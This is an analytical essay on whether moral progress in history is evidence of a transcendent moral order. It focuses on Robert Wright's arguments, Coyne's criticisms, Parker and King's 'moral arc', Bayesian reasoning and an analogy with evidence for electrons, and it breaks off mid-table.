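# Moral progress in history as evidence for a moral order beyond nature

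## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

The argument from moral progress starts from the observation that people have slowly, and with terrible setbacks, come to treat one another better and to believe that they ought to. It concludes that an objective moral order exists beyond nature, and perhaps that some purpose or creator stands behind it. The American journalist Robert Wright is a leading recent advocate. Greenwood, in *The evolution of God*, a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine, reports Wright's view that moral progress might be evidence of a "higher purpose". Wright means a kind of deism, in which the purpose was there from the beginning and works through physical law, with no later intervention.

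Moral progress here means improvement over time in moral beliefs, institutions or conduct. A moral arrow is a long-run direction of improvement that survives reversals and is not an accident. Thirty years of kinder laws in one country would be moral progress but would not show a moral arrow.

### Five claims in one

The argument can sound like a single inference. It contains five claims, and each adds something to the one before it:

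1. Moral beliefs and conduct have changed in a consistent direction.
2. The change is an improvement.
3. The standard by which it is an improvement is objective.
4. That standard is not part of nature.
5. The standard has a source or purpose behind it.

A person can stop anywhere on this list, as the abolition of slavery shows. For most of recorded history, slavery was legal across much of the world, and few writers condemned slavery itself. Parliament voted to end it in most British colonies in 1833, the United States abolished it in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it by law. Someone might accept these dates and still deny that they show a direction. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union held millions of people in forced-labour camps long after Brazil's abolition, and a pessimist could expect the next upheaval to undo legal emancipation.

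Even if the direction is real, calling it an improvement is a further judgement. A relativist will refuse to make it, arguing that modern people measure the past by modern values and naturally find it wanting. Joho the Blog's *Does the moral universe arc?* raises this worry, noting that people always believe their current opinions are right, so history will look to them like progress toward their own views.

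Many people sincerely call the abolition of slavery an improvement but deny that the standard they are using is objective. Such a person may detest slavery and devote her life to fighting it. When she says the world is better without it, she means better by values that she and others hold, and she does not think those values are true in the way that a statement about the boiling point of water is true.

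Her neighbour disagrees. He says that slavery causes misery, breaks up families and stunts lives, and that its wrongness consists in facts like these. In his view, a slaveholder who sincerely approved of slavery was mistaken, much as a doctor who sincerely believed that bleeding cured fevers was mistaken. His standard is objective, but it relies only on facts about the natural world.

A person can also place the moral standard outside nature without claiming that a creator or a built-in purpose lies behind it. Some philosophers think of the wrongness of slavery as a timeless truth that people can grasp by reflection, like the fact that seven is prime, which nobody decreed or discovered by experiment. On that view, people saw that slavery was wrong and some of them acted, but nothing intended it to end. Only someone who adds a creator or a built-in purpose behind the standard has accepted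 the whole argument.

### Realism, naturalism and transcendence

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral antirealism is the view that there are no moral truths, or that they depend on human attitudes. The woman who fights slavery in the name of her own values is an antirealist, so antirealists need not be indifferent to morality.

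Naturalism is the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world studied by the sciences. A naturalist may be an antirealist, but need not be. Someone who thinks the wrongness of slavery consists in the suffering and stunted lives it causes is both a naturalist and a realist. Such a person can fully accept the first three claims on the list: that history has a moral direction, that the direction is upward, and that "upward" is a matter of fact. They first disagree with Wright on the fourth claim.

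A transcendent moral order is a moral standard, or a source of moral direction, that is not part of nature and does not depend on it. People also use "transcendent" for anything that holds across cultures, but a standard can be independent of every culture and still be natural. For example, whether a mushroom is poisonous is a natural fact that does not vary with local opinion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God*, religious believers can join naturalists who are moral realists in defending moral realism. To support the further claim that objective morality needs God, they can cite atheists such as Friedrich Nietzsche and the twentieth-century philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that morality had never had the authority people gave it. Refuting antirealism is therefore only half of what the believer needs, since a naturalist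 can accept moral realism without conceding anything about God.

### How much the evidence has to do

Few defenders of arguments for God now offer them as proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly any interesting philosophical argument outside formal logic has premises that no reasonable person could deny. A fairer test is whether the facts make the conclusion more probable, and by how much.

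The standard measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio above one favours the hypothesis, a ratio below one favours the rival, and a ratio of one favours neither. Multiplying the hypothesis's initial odds by the ratio gives its updated odds. For example, a person might give a higher purpose a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a long run of moral improvement has a 60 percent chance of occurring if there is such a purpose and a 30 percent chance if there is none. The ratio is therefore two, and her odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent.

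Likelihood ratio: 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2

New odds: 2 × (1 to 9) = 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18 percent

The figures are invented, but they show the difference between having some evidence for a claim and having good reason to believe it. Moral progress is evidence of a higher purpose for this person, because it nearly doubles the probability she gives to one, but she should still think there is probably no such purpose. The ratio would have to be 9 to bring her to even odds. A person who began at 50 percent would reach 67 percent on the same evidence, and the two could go on disagreeing without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

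How much evidence an advocate needs therefore depends on which of the two they are asserting. John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Does Evolution Have a "Higher Purpose"?*, quotes Wright as insisting that talk of higher purpose "should be respectable even in a scientific age". A modest likelihood ratio might be enough to make the idea respectable, but it would not justify belief unless the idea was fairly probable to begin with.

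The choice of rival view matters just as much. Suppose someone divides her confidence among three views, and thinks the historical trend is three times as likely if there are objective moral truths for people to discover, whether natural or not, as it is if there are none.

| View | Probability before | Chance of the trend on this view | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral antirealism | 50% | 20% | 25% |
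| Realism, with a natural standard | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Realism, with a transcendent standard | 20% | 60% | 30% |

The probability of a transcendent standard has risen from 20 to 30 percent, so an advocate could truthfully say that history supports it. But it has risen only because antirealism has become less probable. The odds are still 3 to 2 in favor of a natural standard over a transcendent one. An argument such as the philosopher Michael Huemer's, that moral truth best explains the spread of liberal values, could therefore succeed completely without helping to settle whether the standard lies within nature or beyond it. Settling that would take some feature of history that is more probable if the standard lies beyond nature than if it lies within it.

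A hypothesis also gains support only from predictions that could have failed. If a higher purpose is compatible with steady improvement, long stagnation and a final collapse into tyranny, it gives no particular reason to expect improvement, so improvement does little to confirm it. Nearly every defender of a moral arrow adds that it moves "slowly and unevenly", which makes the claim more believable as history but harder to test.

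The case depends on all five claims being true, and together they can't be more probable than any one of them. Someone who gave the first claim a probability of 80 percent, and each later claim 80 percent assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a probability of about 33 percent.

Philosophers often argue about these matters without numbers, by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. This method has both succeeded and failed in astronomy. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but that planet did not exist. The right explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had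 yet thought of. The best available explanation can therefore be false if the true one has not been considered. A perfect fit with the facts is not enough either. The hypothesis that a spirit wanted precisely this history would fit them perfectly, but hardly anyone considers that a reason to believe in such a spirit.

The usual moral argument for God is that there are objective moral facts and God best explains them, so God probably exists. The argument from progress adds the course of history to the facts that need explaining.

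### Kant's sign and Parker's arc

In *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), Immanuel Kant asked whether the human race is constantly improving. He saw that a list of past improvements could not settle the matter, because progress may always reverse. He wanted a "historical sign", an event that would reveal a lasting tendency in human beings, and he found it in the reaction of people who watched the French Revolution from outside.

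Those onlookers openly sided with the revolutionaries, though they had nothing to gain and saying so could be dangerous. Kant concluded that humanity has a common character, because the sympathy was universal, and that this character is moral, or at least has the makings of being so, because the sympathy was disinterested. The inference did not depend on how the Revolution turned out. He wrote that it might fail, or be so full of "misery and atrocities" that no decent person would choose to repeat it. Burdman, in *Between Enthusiasm and Sublimity*, observes that the sign works only indirectly, and that commentators have found the passage perplexing because Kant held elsewhere that overthrowing a sovereign always violates moral duty.

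The sign is weaker evidence than Kant claimed. He thought that only a moral disposition could have caused such sympathy, but people may also cheer a distant revolution because they resent their own rulers, or because the bloodshed is happening to somebody else. The danger of speaking up suggests that the onlookers were sincere, but it doesn't show what moved them. Even if Kant was right about the cause, he placed it "within the human race", so a naturalist can accept it. Kant also argued from morality to God, but that argument doesn't depend on the direction of history. He thought that a moral person must aim at a world in which the virtuous are happy, and cannot rationally do so without believing that nature allows for it.

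The image of a moral arc, which most people now associate with the subject, comes from Theodore Parker, a Unitarian minister in Boston who campaigned against slavery. His sermon "Of Justice and the Conscience" appeared in a collection of 1853. In the excerpt printed with Theodore Parker Unitarian Universalist Church's *About That Arc* (2019), he first appeals to observation, saying that the facts of the world show "a continual and progressive triumph of the right". He then says that he does not pretend to understand the moral universe, because the arc is long and his eye "reaches but little ways". He cannot work out the curve from what he has seen, but he can "divine it by conscience", and he is sure that it bends towards justice.

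Parker says outright that his conviction goes further than his evidence. This did not trouble him, because he did not think that people learn about justice by observation. The further passages in Joho the Blog show that he thought we discover the laws of matter by watching matter obey them, but cannot discover the moral law from the record of what people have done, because they constantly break it. He believed that God has given people conscience so that they can know the moral law. He also told his congregation that justice is not always done on earth, and reminded them of three million slaves whose labour paid for other Americans' enjoyment.

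Parker's confidence rested on God. He said wrong could endure only "when God fails and there is no God". The Rev. Anne Bancroft, whose own sermon follows the excerpt, concludes that for Parker justice is essentially God's doing, and asks her congregation what becomes of the arc once people are no longer sure of God. The historian Nico Slate similarly concludes in *Hope, Faith, and Metaphor in African American History*, an essay for the African American Intellectual History Society, that Parker's vision was ultimately an act of faith, despite all his examples of justice triumphant.

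Later versions of the passage left most of this out. Oxford Alumni's *A Footnote to Truth* traces how, by 1918, it had been shortened to the sentence people now quote, that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. The shortened version omits the admission that the speaker cannot see far enough to make this prediction.

Martin Luther King Jr. tied the arc to God again. In December 1956, after a year of the Montgomery bus boycott, he spoke of it together with the faith that "God struggles with us". In *Our God is Marching On!*, his speech at the end of the march from Selma to Montgomery, King (1965) leads up to the line with verses about God standing "within the shadow" and watching over his own. Earlier in the speech, he had said that no broad highways lead "easily and inevitably to quick solutions". At the close of a lecture a year later, reproduced by the Unitarian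 Universalist Association (UUA), he based the certainty of winning on the nation's heritage and the "eternal will of the almighty God".

Barack Obama gave the sentence a more secular meaning in 2008, when he told an audience in Indiana that the arc does not bend on its own but because people put their hands on it. An atheist could accept this version as it stands. AAIHS contrasts it with King's usage, reading Obama's as a story of national progress and King's as one of Christian redemption.

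Parker and King reasoned from God to history. They were already sure that God is just, so they could be sure that injustice would not last, even if a bad decade suggested otherwise. Wright reasons from history to a possible purpose, so he cannot start with their certainty. If the history we can observe is too short to show where it is heading, Parker can still rely on his conscience, but an argument that starts from history, as Wright's does, loses its premise.

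## How does Robert Wright argue from history to a possible higher purpose?

In *Nonzero* (2000), Robert Wright argued that biological evolution and human history both tend toward greater complexity. In *The Evolution of God* (2009), he argued that Jewish, Christian and Muslim ideas about God have grown more tolerant over the long run, with many relapses, as societies have grown larger. He explains both trends by ordinary causes such as trade, war and technology, and only then asks whether something might have set the process going for a purpose.

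Together the books make an argument in five steps:

1. New technology keeps increasing the number of people with whom any one person can gain or lose together.
2. People tend to extend tolerance, and sometimes moral concern, to those from whom they can gain.
3. Their ideas about what God wants change to match.
4. This widening of concern brings people closer to moral truth.
5. A natural process that tends toward moral truth is some evidence of a higher purpose.

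A historian could test the first three without any view about God. Testing the fourth requires a view about what is morally true, and testing the fifth requires a view about what a world with a purpose would look like.

### Why interdependence might breed tolerance

Wright takes his main idea from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. A relationship is non-zero-sum if both sides can gain or lose together. In Metanexus' *Nonzero*, an essay summarising his book, Wright gives the example of the three Apollo 13 astronauts trying to get their damaged spacecraft home in 1970. The outcome would be equally good or bad for all of them. Most relationships are more mixed. A merchant and a customer may both want a sale but disagree about the price.

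Wright thinks one pattern recurs throughout history. A new technology lets people deal profitably with others further away. They develop the institutions they need to secure the profit, and end up depending on more people. He grants that such dealings can leave everyone worse off and that the powerful often exploit the weak, but he thinks mutual benefit has outweighed exploitation over the long run. He considers the growth of complexity, in both nature and society, so probable "as to border on the inevitable".

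Wright argues that people become more tolerant when tolerance benefits them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, who noted that in the fifth century BCE Greeks often regarded people from other Greek cities as less than human, and sometimes enslaved or massacred them. Greeks later came to think that people in other Greek cities deserved decent treatment. Wright thinks this happened because the cities needed one another against Persia. The dates are a problem for this explanation, because Athens killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children in 416 BCE, more than sixty years after Greek cities had joined forces to defeat the Persian invasion. He could answer that the cities needed each other less by then, but that would mean the tolerance lasted only as long as the need.

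Wright also sees a danger in relying on enemies to bring people together. Bonds within a group often come with hatred of outsiders, and he jokes that the universe seems to have a law of "conservation of antipathy". He thinks it is not really a law, because trade can draw people together without a common enemy, and people can also unite against a threat that isn't human. He supports the second point with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who split boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups came to hate each other, and there was a riot. Sherif then gave them shared problems, including a broken-down truck and a failed water pipe, and some of the enemies became lasting friends.

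The experiment shows that a common threat without a common enemy can reduce hostility. But Sherif chose problems that the boys could solve in an afternoon by working together. Climate change, Wright's example of a modern shared threat, is harder because each country can benefit from other countries' emissions cuts without making any itself.

### An illustration: two cities and a road

A simple game shows how much cooperation self-interest can produce. Two cities meet from time to time, and whenever they meet, each chooses to trade or raid. The table gives one city's payoff, using invented numbers.

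| | Neighbour trades | Neighbour raids |
|---|---|---|
| **City trades** | R = 2 | S = −3 |
| **City raids** | T = 6 | P = 0 |

If the two cities meet only once, each does better by raiding, whatever the other does. Raiding earns it 6 instead of 2 if the other city doesn't raid, and 0 instead of −3 if it does. Both cities therefore raid and get nothing, although both could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

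Suppose instead that after each meeting there is a chance, *w*, that the cities will meet again. Each city trades until the other raids it, and from then on it always raids. A city that keeps trading can expect 2 now, 2*w* from the next meeting, 2*w*² from the one after that and so on, which adds up to 2 ÷ (1 − *w*). A city that raids gets 6 at once and nothing afterwards. In general, trade is stable if:

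R ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P ÷ (1 − *w*)

This rearranges to:

*w* ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 0) = 0.67

The cities will keep trading only if the chance of another meeting is at least about two in three. A new road then makes it cheaper to move goods, which raises the payoff from mutual trade from 2 to 5. The threshold falls to (6 − 5) ÷ (6 − 0), or about 0.17. If the chance of meeting again is one half, continued trade is worth 4 without the road and 10 with it, compared with 6 from a raid.

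A peace that would have collapsed can now last, even though nobody in either city has become kinder. The strength of Wright's mechanism is that it explains how cooperation can spread among people who care only about themselves, and why a new technology might make it spread.

The game doesn't guarantee that outcome. If each city expects the other to raid, raiding is still its best reply, however good the road is. Raiders can also use the road. If it doubles the prize for a successful raid, from 6 to 12, the threshold falls only to (12 − 5) ÷ (12 − 0), or 0.58. Since P is zero here, the threshold is 1 − R/T, so a technology makes peace easier only if it raises the rewards of trade by a larger proportion than the rewards of attack. Wright's argument therefore also needs the historical claim that technology has usually done so.

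The game also doesn't show whether anyone has gained moral insight. The citizens might trade because they have come to see their neighbours as equals, or because they have calculated that trade benefits them. The same calculation could lead them to agree to trade in captives from a third city. European merchants and some West African rulers both profited from the Atlantic slave trade, so their relationship was non-zero-sum, but it was a catastrophe for the people they bought and sold.

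### The evidence from scripture

The Bible and the Qur'an both contain commands to kill unbelievers and passages that recommend living peacefully beside them. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Wright compared scripture to a menu and asked why people choose one passage over another. He answered that believers find tolerance in their religion when they think they can do business with outsiders, and hostility when they feel threatened. He thinks the same dynamic explains why people wrote such different passages.

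Wright's most detailed case is ancient Israel. The Bible blames King Solomon's foreign wives for the altars he built to foreign gods. Wright thinks the marriages and the altars were both diplomacy, since a king who wanted allies would marry into their families and honour their gods. A couple of centuries later, the prophet Hosea demanded that Israel worship only its own god, Yahweh, and also complained that foreigners were devouring the country's strength. In the sixth century BCE, the Babylonians conquered the Israelites and deported their elite. Wright believes that full monotheism, the belief that only one god exists, arose during this exile and was vengeful at first.

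The Persians then conquered Babylon and let the exiles go home. Wright argues that books written after their return describe a more generous God. The Book of Ruth gives King David an ancestor from Moab, whose people earlier texts treat as enemies. In the Book of Jonah, God pities the people of Nineveh, the Assyrian capital, because they "do not know their right hand from their left". Israel and its old enemies now belonged to the same empire, so their relationship had changed from zero-sum to non-zero-sum.

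The case depends on the dates of these books, which Wright acknowledges are sharply disputed among scholars. There is also evidence on the other side from the same period, since the books of Ezra and Nehemiah describe Jewish leaders under Persian rule condemning marriages to foreign women, including Moabites. Life in the Persian Empire was evidently compatible with either attitude.

Wright treats the apostle Paul as a sincere believer who was also an entrepreneur. In a 2010 interview with Krista Tippett, he said that Paul wanted a church that spanned the Roman Empire and so had to preach a love that crossed national lines. For Wright, this explains Paul's statement that there is neither Jew nor Greek, because all are one in Christ. In Wright's account, Muhammad first hoped to form a coalition with Jews and Christians, and early Muslims prayed toward Jerusalem and observed Yom Kippur. Wright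 argues that the Quran's harsh verses came when that project failed. He notes that Muslim scholars recognised long ago that the verses from Muhammad's time in Mecca differ in tone from those from after his move to Medina, where his political situation was different.

In The New Republic's *Creationism For Liberals*, Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, accuses Wright of choosing the scriptural evidence that suits him. Coyne says that Wright finds a growing emphasis on love from the earliest gospel, Mark, to the latest, John. But Mark already contains the command to love one's neighbour, and John leaves out the parable of the Good Samaritan. Paul's letters, which Coyne says Wright treats as the culmination of this trend, are older than all four gospels. The line about Jew and Greek offers unity only to those who accept Christ. Coyne also points out that the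 later verses of the Qur'an are less tolerant than the earlier ones, and that Islamic tradition gives the later ones precedence where they conflict.

Wright replied in *Defending 'The Evolution of God'* that he had made several of these points himself. He had written that monotheism was born in a mood closer to hatred than to love, that Paul's love was mainly for fellow Christians, that the Meccan verses were the more tolerant ones, and that it was unclear whether Paul's mission ended in moral progress. He credited Israel's later tolerance to the Persian Empire, and would have expected the same change if Israel had kept its many gods. Coyne answered in the same exchange by citing other passages from the book, including one in which Wright says that Paul came close to telling Christians to love their enemies. Coyne also argued that the lasting precedence of the harsher Quranic verses contradicts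 any long-term trend toward tolerance.

Wright's replies defend his account of why religious attitudes change, but they weaken scripture as evidence that those attitudes improve. Muhammad's years in Medina fit his theory as well as the Persian period does, because the tone of scripture worsened as relations did. But if tolerance rises and falls with people's interests, these cases do not show a long-term trend. Wright needs a separate claim for that, which is that people's interests have become increasingly entangled over thousands of years.

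Coyne's other main objection is that Wright's reasoning is circular. Wright says that a wider scope for mutual gain best explains certain inclusive verses in the Qur'an, and that Muslim leaders "seem" to have acquired an incentive to cooperate with other faiths. Coyne replies that mutual gain is what Wright has to prove. Coyne is right about this passage, because Wright infers the incentive from the tolerance it is supposed to explain. The objection has less force against the Israelite case, because historians know about the Persian conquest from sources other than the books of Ruth and Jonah. In his published reply, Wright lists four misrepresentations, none of which concerns circularity.

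### From tolerance to moral truth

Wright still has to show that people who become more tolerant are learning something true. He told Bill Moyers Journal (2009) that natural selection gives everyone the illusion of being special, because animals that put themselves first leave more offspring. Since it can't be true that each person matters more than everyone else, someone who sheds the illusion is moving toward the truth. In the Tippett interview, Wright explained how self-interest could start this process. People first take outsiders' interests into account because it benefits them, then think the matter through and reach conclusions about what is morally true. He suggested that "maybe history is set up to be revelation".

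This is a better argument than equating tolerance with truth, but it proves less than Wright needs. A moral antirealist can agree that nobody is objectively more important than anyone else, since on that view nobody is objectively important at all. Losing a false belief about one's own importance is an intellectual gain, but it doesn't by itself show that strangers matter.

Wright's argument also does not place moral truth outside nature. When Moyers asked what he meant by moral truth being "out there", Wright replied that he should be careful, and that he did not know exactly what he meant by "transcendent". He said he might mean beyond human comprehension, or prior to the creation of the universe. The first meaning would not be enough for a moral order beyond nature, since something natural can also be too difficult for people to understand.

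### From direction to purpose

Wright doesn't think a direction is enough to show a purpose, because water always flows downhill and nobody takes that as a sign that it has a goal. He argues that evolution shares other features with purposeful things, and compares it to a growing plant. In *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, Wright (2016) even claims that the biologist Richard Dawkins, while debunking one argument for a purpose behind life, unwittingly laid the foundation for another.

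In Metanexus, Wright distinguishes a larger purpose, which might not be good, from a higher one, and begins his case for a higher purpose with consciousness. He attributes to mainstream behavioural science the view that feelings do nothing. On this view, nerve signals pull a hand away from a hot stove and the pain is only a by-product, so it is a mystery why consciousness exists. Wright then imagines a planet of intelligent organisms that feel nothing, and says there would be no right or wrong there. He finds it suggestive that consciousness, the source of life's moral meaning, is also the hardest thing for science to explain. He adds that evolution was always likely to produce complex brains, and that consciousness probably accompanies complex information processing.

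Many philosophers and scientists would reject the starting point because they think pain is itself a brain process that helps to move the hand, so natural selection could have favoured it. If consciousness does accompany certain kinds of information processing, that could simply be a law of nature. Wright also concedes that consciousness is morally neutral, because a creature that can feel joy can also suffer. He says that if suffering predominated, one might well suspect that the higher purpose was evil. His argument therefore depends on history having a moral direction.

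Coyne objects that evolution is a poor model for the growth of cooperation. Wright attributes much of the increase in biological complexity to arms races, in which each species has to improve because its rivals do. But arms races are zero-sum, since every advance by the cheetah is a loss for the gazelle. Coyne adds that natural selection itself is a competition in which winners displace losers.

Wright agrees that natural selection is "cutthroat" at its core. But he argues that the genes in one animal survive or perish together, much like the Apollo 13 astronauts, so competition between animals favors cooperation inside each of them. This makes the moral comparison less comforting. Soldiers in an army also cooperate in order to fight, and if cooperation inside the cheetah evolved because it helps the cheetah kill gazelles, the trend toward complexity could just as well be a trend toward more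 effective conflict.

### What Wright concluded, and what Coyne said he concluded

Wright's conclusion is modest. In passages that Coyne's review quotes, he says that a moral direction in history would be evidence that "there's some point to it all", and that the growth of the human idea of God is "maybe not massive evidence but some evidence" of a higher purpose. He told Bill Moyers Journal that he does not try to make a convincing case that God exists, and that the god whose history he traces is, in the first instance, an illusion. He also thinks an all-powerful and perfectly good God is the hardest kind to find evidence for, because the world contains so much cruelty.

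Coyne, however, wrote in The New Republic that Wright believes the whole process is "driven by God, who is pulling society toward moral perfection". Wright protested at length on his own website, and Coyne reproduced the protest, with his answers, in Why Evolution Is True's *Response to Robert Wright* (2009). Wright quoted his book's statement that its account of moral direction "has been a materialist account", meaning one that relies only on physical causes and has no need to look for a mystical force. He said that if there was a God, it was the non-intervening God of deism, who would "drive" history only in the sense that Henry Ford drives every Ford. He was agnostic about whether even that God exists.

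He also complained that Coyne had quoted him as if he believed that God wisely set up a world in which self-interest leads people to wisdom. Wright said that the quoted sentence from his book describes the theology of ancient Hebrew wisdom literature.

Coyne stood by his criticism, saying that the sentence perfectly summed up what Wright was offering to believers. He argued that Ford built cars but let the drivers choose where to go, whereas Wright's God would have built in the destination, like an autopilot. Coyne accused Wright of avoiding a clear position so that secular and religious readers could each find what they wanted. In an earlier post, Why Evolution Is True's *Robert Wright* (2009), he said that many reviewers had welcomed the book as a guide to defending religious faith. But a reviewer for Christianity Today described Wright as an unbeliever who thinks it is good for other people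 to believe.

Wright's account of what he claimed is more accurate than Coyne's. The words "driven" and "pulling" suggest a God who keeps acting, which Wright explicitly denied, and a critic should not attribute a sentence to an author who was describing someone else's theology. Coyne apologised for one smaller error, which arose because he had worked from proofs. In them Wright called a Qur'anic verse the "culmination" of a growing inclusiveness, and Coyne missed that the finished book said "peak".

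But Coyne is right about the Ford. A God who designed natural selection to produce moral beings has done more than start the universe, and Wright's materialist history does not rule out such a God. Coyne also has reason to complain about the hedging. Readers who are told that there is "some evidence" of a purpose need to know roughly how much, and "maybe not massive" is vague.

Coyne goes too far when he suggests that Wright cannot offer evidence of divinity and remain agnostic. Evidence can make a higher purpose more probable and still leave a sensible person undecided. Wright also overstates his case when he claims, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Ultimate Question* (2009), that the critique "basically collapses" once readers correct Coyne's errors. The charges that Wright selected his evidence and reasoned in a circle do not depend on whether he thinks God drives history.

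Wright also hedges about history itself, and this hedge matters more to his argument than the dispute over God. At the end of his Metanexus essay, he says that life on Earth now seems to be producing more good relative to bad, or at least to be giving people the chance to make it do so. In 2010 he told Tippett that the world seems to be set up so that people either widen their compassion or face "social chaos and collapse". If life is producing more good, the evidence for a purpose is that people have actually improved. If people only have the chance to bring this about, the evidence is that they face a high-stakes choice, which they would have faced even if they had chosen badly. This second version is easier to defend, but actual moral progress does much less to support it.

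### *The God Test*

In *The God Test* (June 2026), Wright applies the same history to artificial intelligence. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, he presents AI as the climax of the process that began with the origin of life. But he barely argues for a purpose. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, an interview from the week of publication, he says that evolution plainly has a direction but that this doesn't mean it has a purpose, and that he saved almost all of that discussion for the book's appendix. He is agnostic about whether a god set the test. If evolution does have a purpose, he says, its source might be an intelligent being or a mindless process of selection among universes, an idea he takes from the physicist Lee Smolin.

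Wright built his 2026 book, *The God Test*, around the idea that the moral outcome depends on what people do. In *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) explain that the title mainly refers to the kind of test God sets in the Bible, where people can be saved if they become better. Wright expects technology to join humanity into a "global brain" whatever people do, but they can build it carefully and cooperatively, or it can emerge from crisis and end in tyranny. Kirkus Reviews (2026) quotes his view that technological evolution "strongly encourages us" to become better people, and he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, that very good things can happen "if you do the right thing". In 2000 he had mentioned this condition only as a fallback, the least that history might have given us, and in 2009 he told Moyers that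 the necessary moral progress was "not assured".

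## Do the analogies with electrons and growing organisms hold?

Wright uses three analogies to defend the inference from a moral direction in history to a source behind it. He compares belief in God with belief in electrons, life on Earth with a growing animal, and the logic of mutual gain with the Logos, an ancient idea of a rational order in the world. An analogy works only if the two cases are alike in the respect that matters. For example, a whale's resemblance to a fish is a good reason to expect that it can swim, but a bad reason to expect that it has gills.

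### Electrons and the source of the moral order

In the afterword to *The Evolution of God*, Wright points out that nobody has seen an electron and that trying to imagine one "ties our minds in knots". Some physicists and philosophers therefore wonder whether electrons exist. Others think something is there, and that an imperfect idea of it is better than none. They notice patterns, such as the behaviour of electricity, and call their source the electron. A believer, Wright says, notices patterns in the moral world and calls their source God. On this view, God is "that unknown thing that is the source of the moral order", and is the reason living things have feelings and history has a moral direction. Wright offers this as an argument a believer could use.

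The comparison could support the modest conclusion that it is sometimes reasonable to believe in things nobody can picture, or the bold one that believers have the same kind of reason to believe in God as physicists have to believe in electrons. Bold versions still appear in the press. In *More god touting this time in the Atlantic*, Coyne (2025) criticises a column that he reads as arguing that God is as likely to exist as anything unseen that science accepts.

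The philosopher Troy Jollimore, who reviewed Wright's book for Truthdig, accepts only the modest conclusion. He says physicists do know what an electron is, because they can list its properties and have strong evidence that the list is mostly right. They just can't picture it. Believing in something nobody can picture is much easier to defend than believing in something nobody can describe at all.

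John Horgan makes a related complaint in Scientific American. He calls Wright's comparison negative theology, the tradition that says God exists but whatever people think about him is probably wrong. He asks, as David Hume did, how mystics who find God wholly incomprehensible differ from sceptics who say the first cause of everything is unknown. Wright does suggest one property, love, though he admits that this may look like "a strained, even desperate intellectual maneuver". Physicists gave the electron a charge and a mass because they had measured them, but nobody has a comparable way to find out whether the source of the moral order is loving.

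In The New Republic, Coyne objects that scientists test their explanations and drop those that fail, and that people of every faith and culture can agree on the results. Religions make conflicting claims, and he thinks nobody can settle whether Christians are right about Jesus or Muslims about Muhammad. Those examples don't address Wright's argument, which requires only a source of moral order and doesn't depend on whether Christianity or Islam is true. But people also disagree about the source. Many Buddhists believe that good and bad actions have fitting consequences through karma, without a creator arranging them. A secular historian may see the same moral trend as Wright and attribute it to trade and literacy.

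Physicists once disagreed about the electron in much the same way. In the 1890s, many German physicists thought cathode rays, the glowing beams inside a nearly empty glass tube, were waves, while many British physicists thought they were streams of particles. Both sides saw the same pattern, and only further evidence could show what produced it.

### What made physicists believe in electrons

In 1897, J. J. Thomson in Cambridge measured how electric and magnetic fields bend cathode rays. In simplified form, his reasoning starts with a particle of charge *e*, mass *m* and speed *v*. An electric field *E* pushes it with a force *eE*, and a magnetic field *B* pushes it with a force *evB*. If the experimenter sets the two fields against each other so that the beam runs straight, the forces are equal and the speed must be *E/B*. With the electric field switched off, the beam curves in a circle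 of radius *r*, and therefore:

*e/m* = *v* ÷ (*Br*) = *E* ÷ (*B*²*r*)

An experimenter can measure every quantity on the right-hand side. Thomson got roughly the same ratio whichever gas was in the tube and whichever metal he used for the electrodes. It was about a thousand times the ratio for a charged hydrogen atom, which suggested a particle far lighter than any atom.

Other methods gave consistent results. In 1896, Pieter Zeeman found that a magnetic field broadens the lines in the light from glowing sodium. Using Hendrik Lorentz's theory, he calculated the charge-to-mass ratio of whatever was giving off the light, and the result was close to Thomson's. Robert Millikan later studied tiny charged drops of oil between metal plates and found that their charges were always whole-number multiples of one small unit. His 1913 value for that unit was within one percent of the modern figure.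 The sodium and oil-drop experiments relied on such different phenomena that the same mistake is unlikely to have affected both.

The electron also led to predictions that nobody would otherwise have made. In 1924, Louis de Broglie proposed that a moving particle has a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by its momentum. Three years later, Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer bounced electrons off a nickel crystal and saw the kind of pattern that waves make. For electrons accelerated through 54 volts, de Broglie's formula gives a wavelength of 0.167 nanometres, and they measured 0.165.

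The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that the best reason to believe in electrons was that people use them. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes an experiment at Stanford in which physicists looked for fractions of the electron's charge on a small ball of niobium. One of them told him that they changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real." The physicists were using electrons as a tool to study something else. Hacking's argument also explains why belief in electrons could survive large changes in theory, since Thomson and de Broglie could have used the same beam despite having very different ideas of what an electron was.

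Some philosophers reject this conclusion. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. Wright is correct that doubts about electrons are respectable, but they don't help a believer. If van Fraassen is right, a careful person could remain agnostic about electrons and would have at least as much reason to remain agnostic about God.

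The table sets out what comparable evidence for a moral source would look like.

| Evidence for electrons | Moral counterpart | What Wright can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured charge and mass | A property of the source that people can check | Love, but no way to check it |
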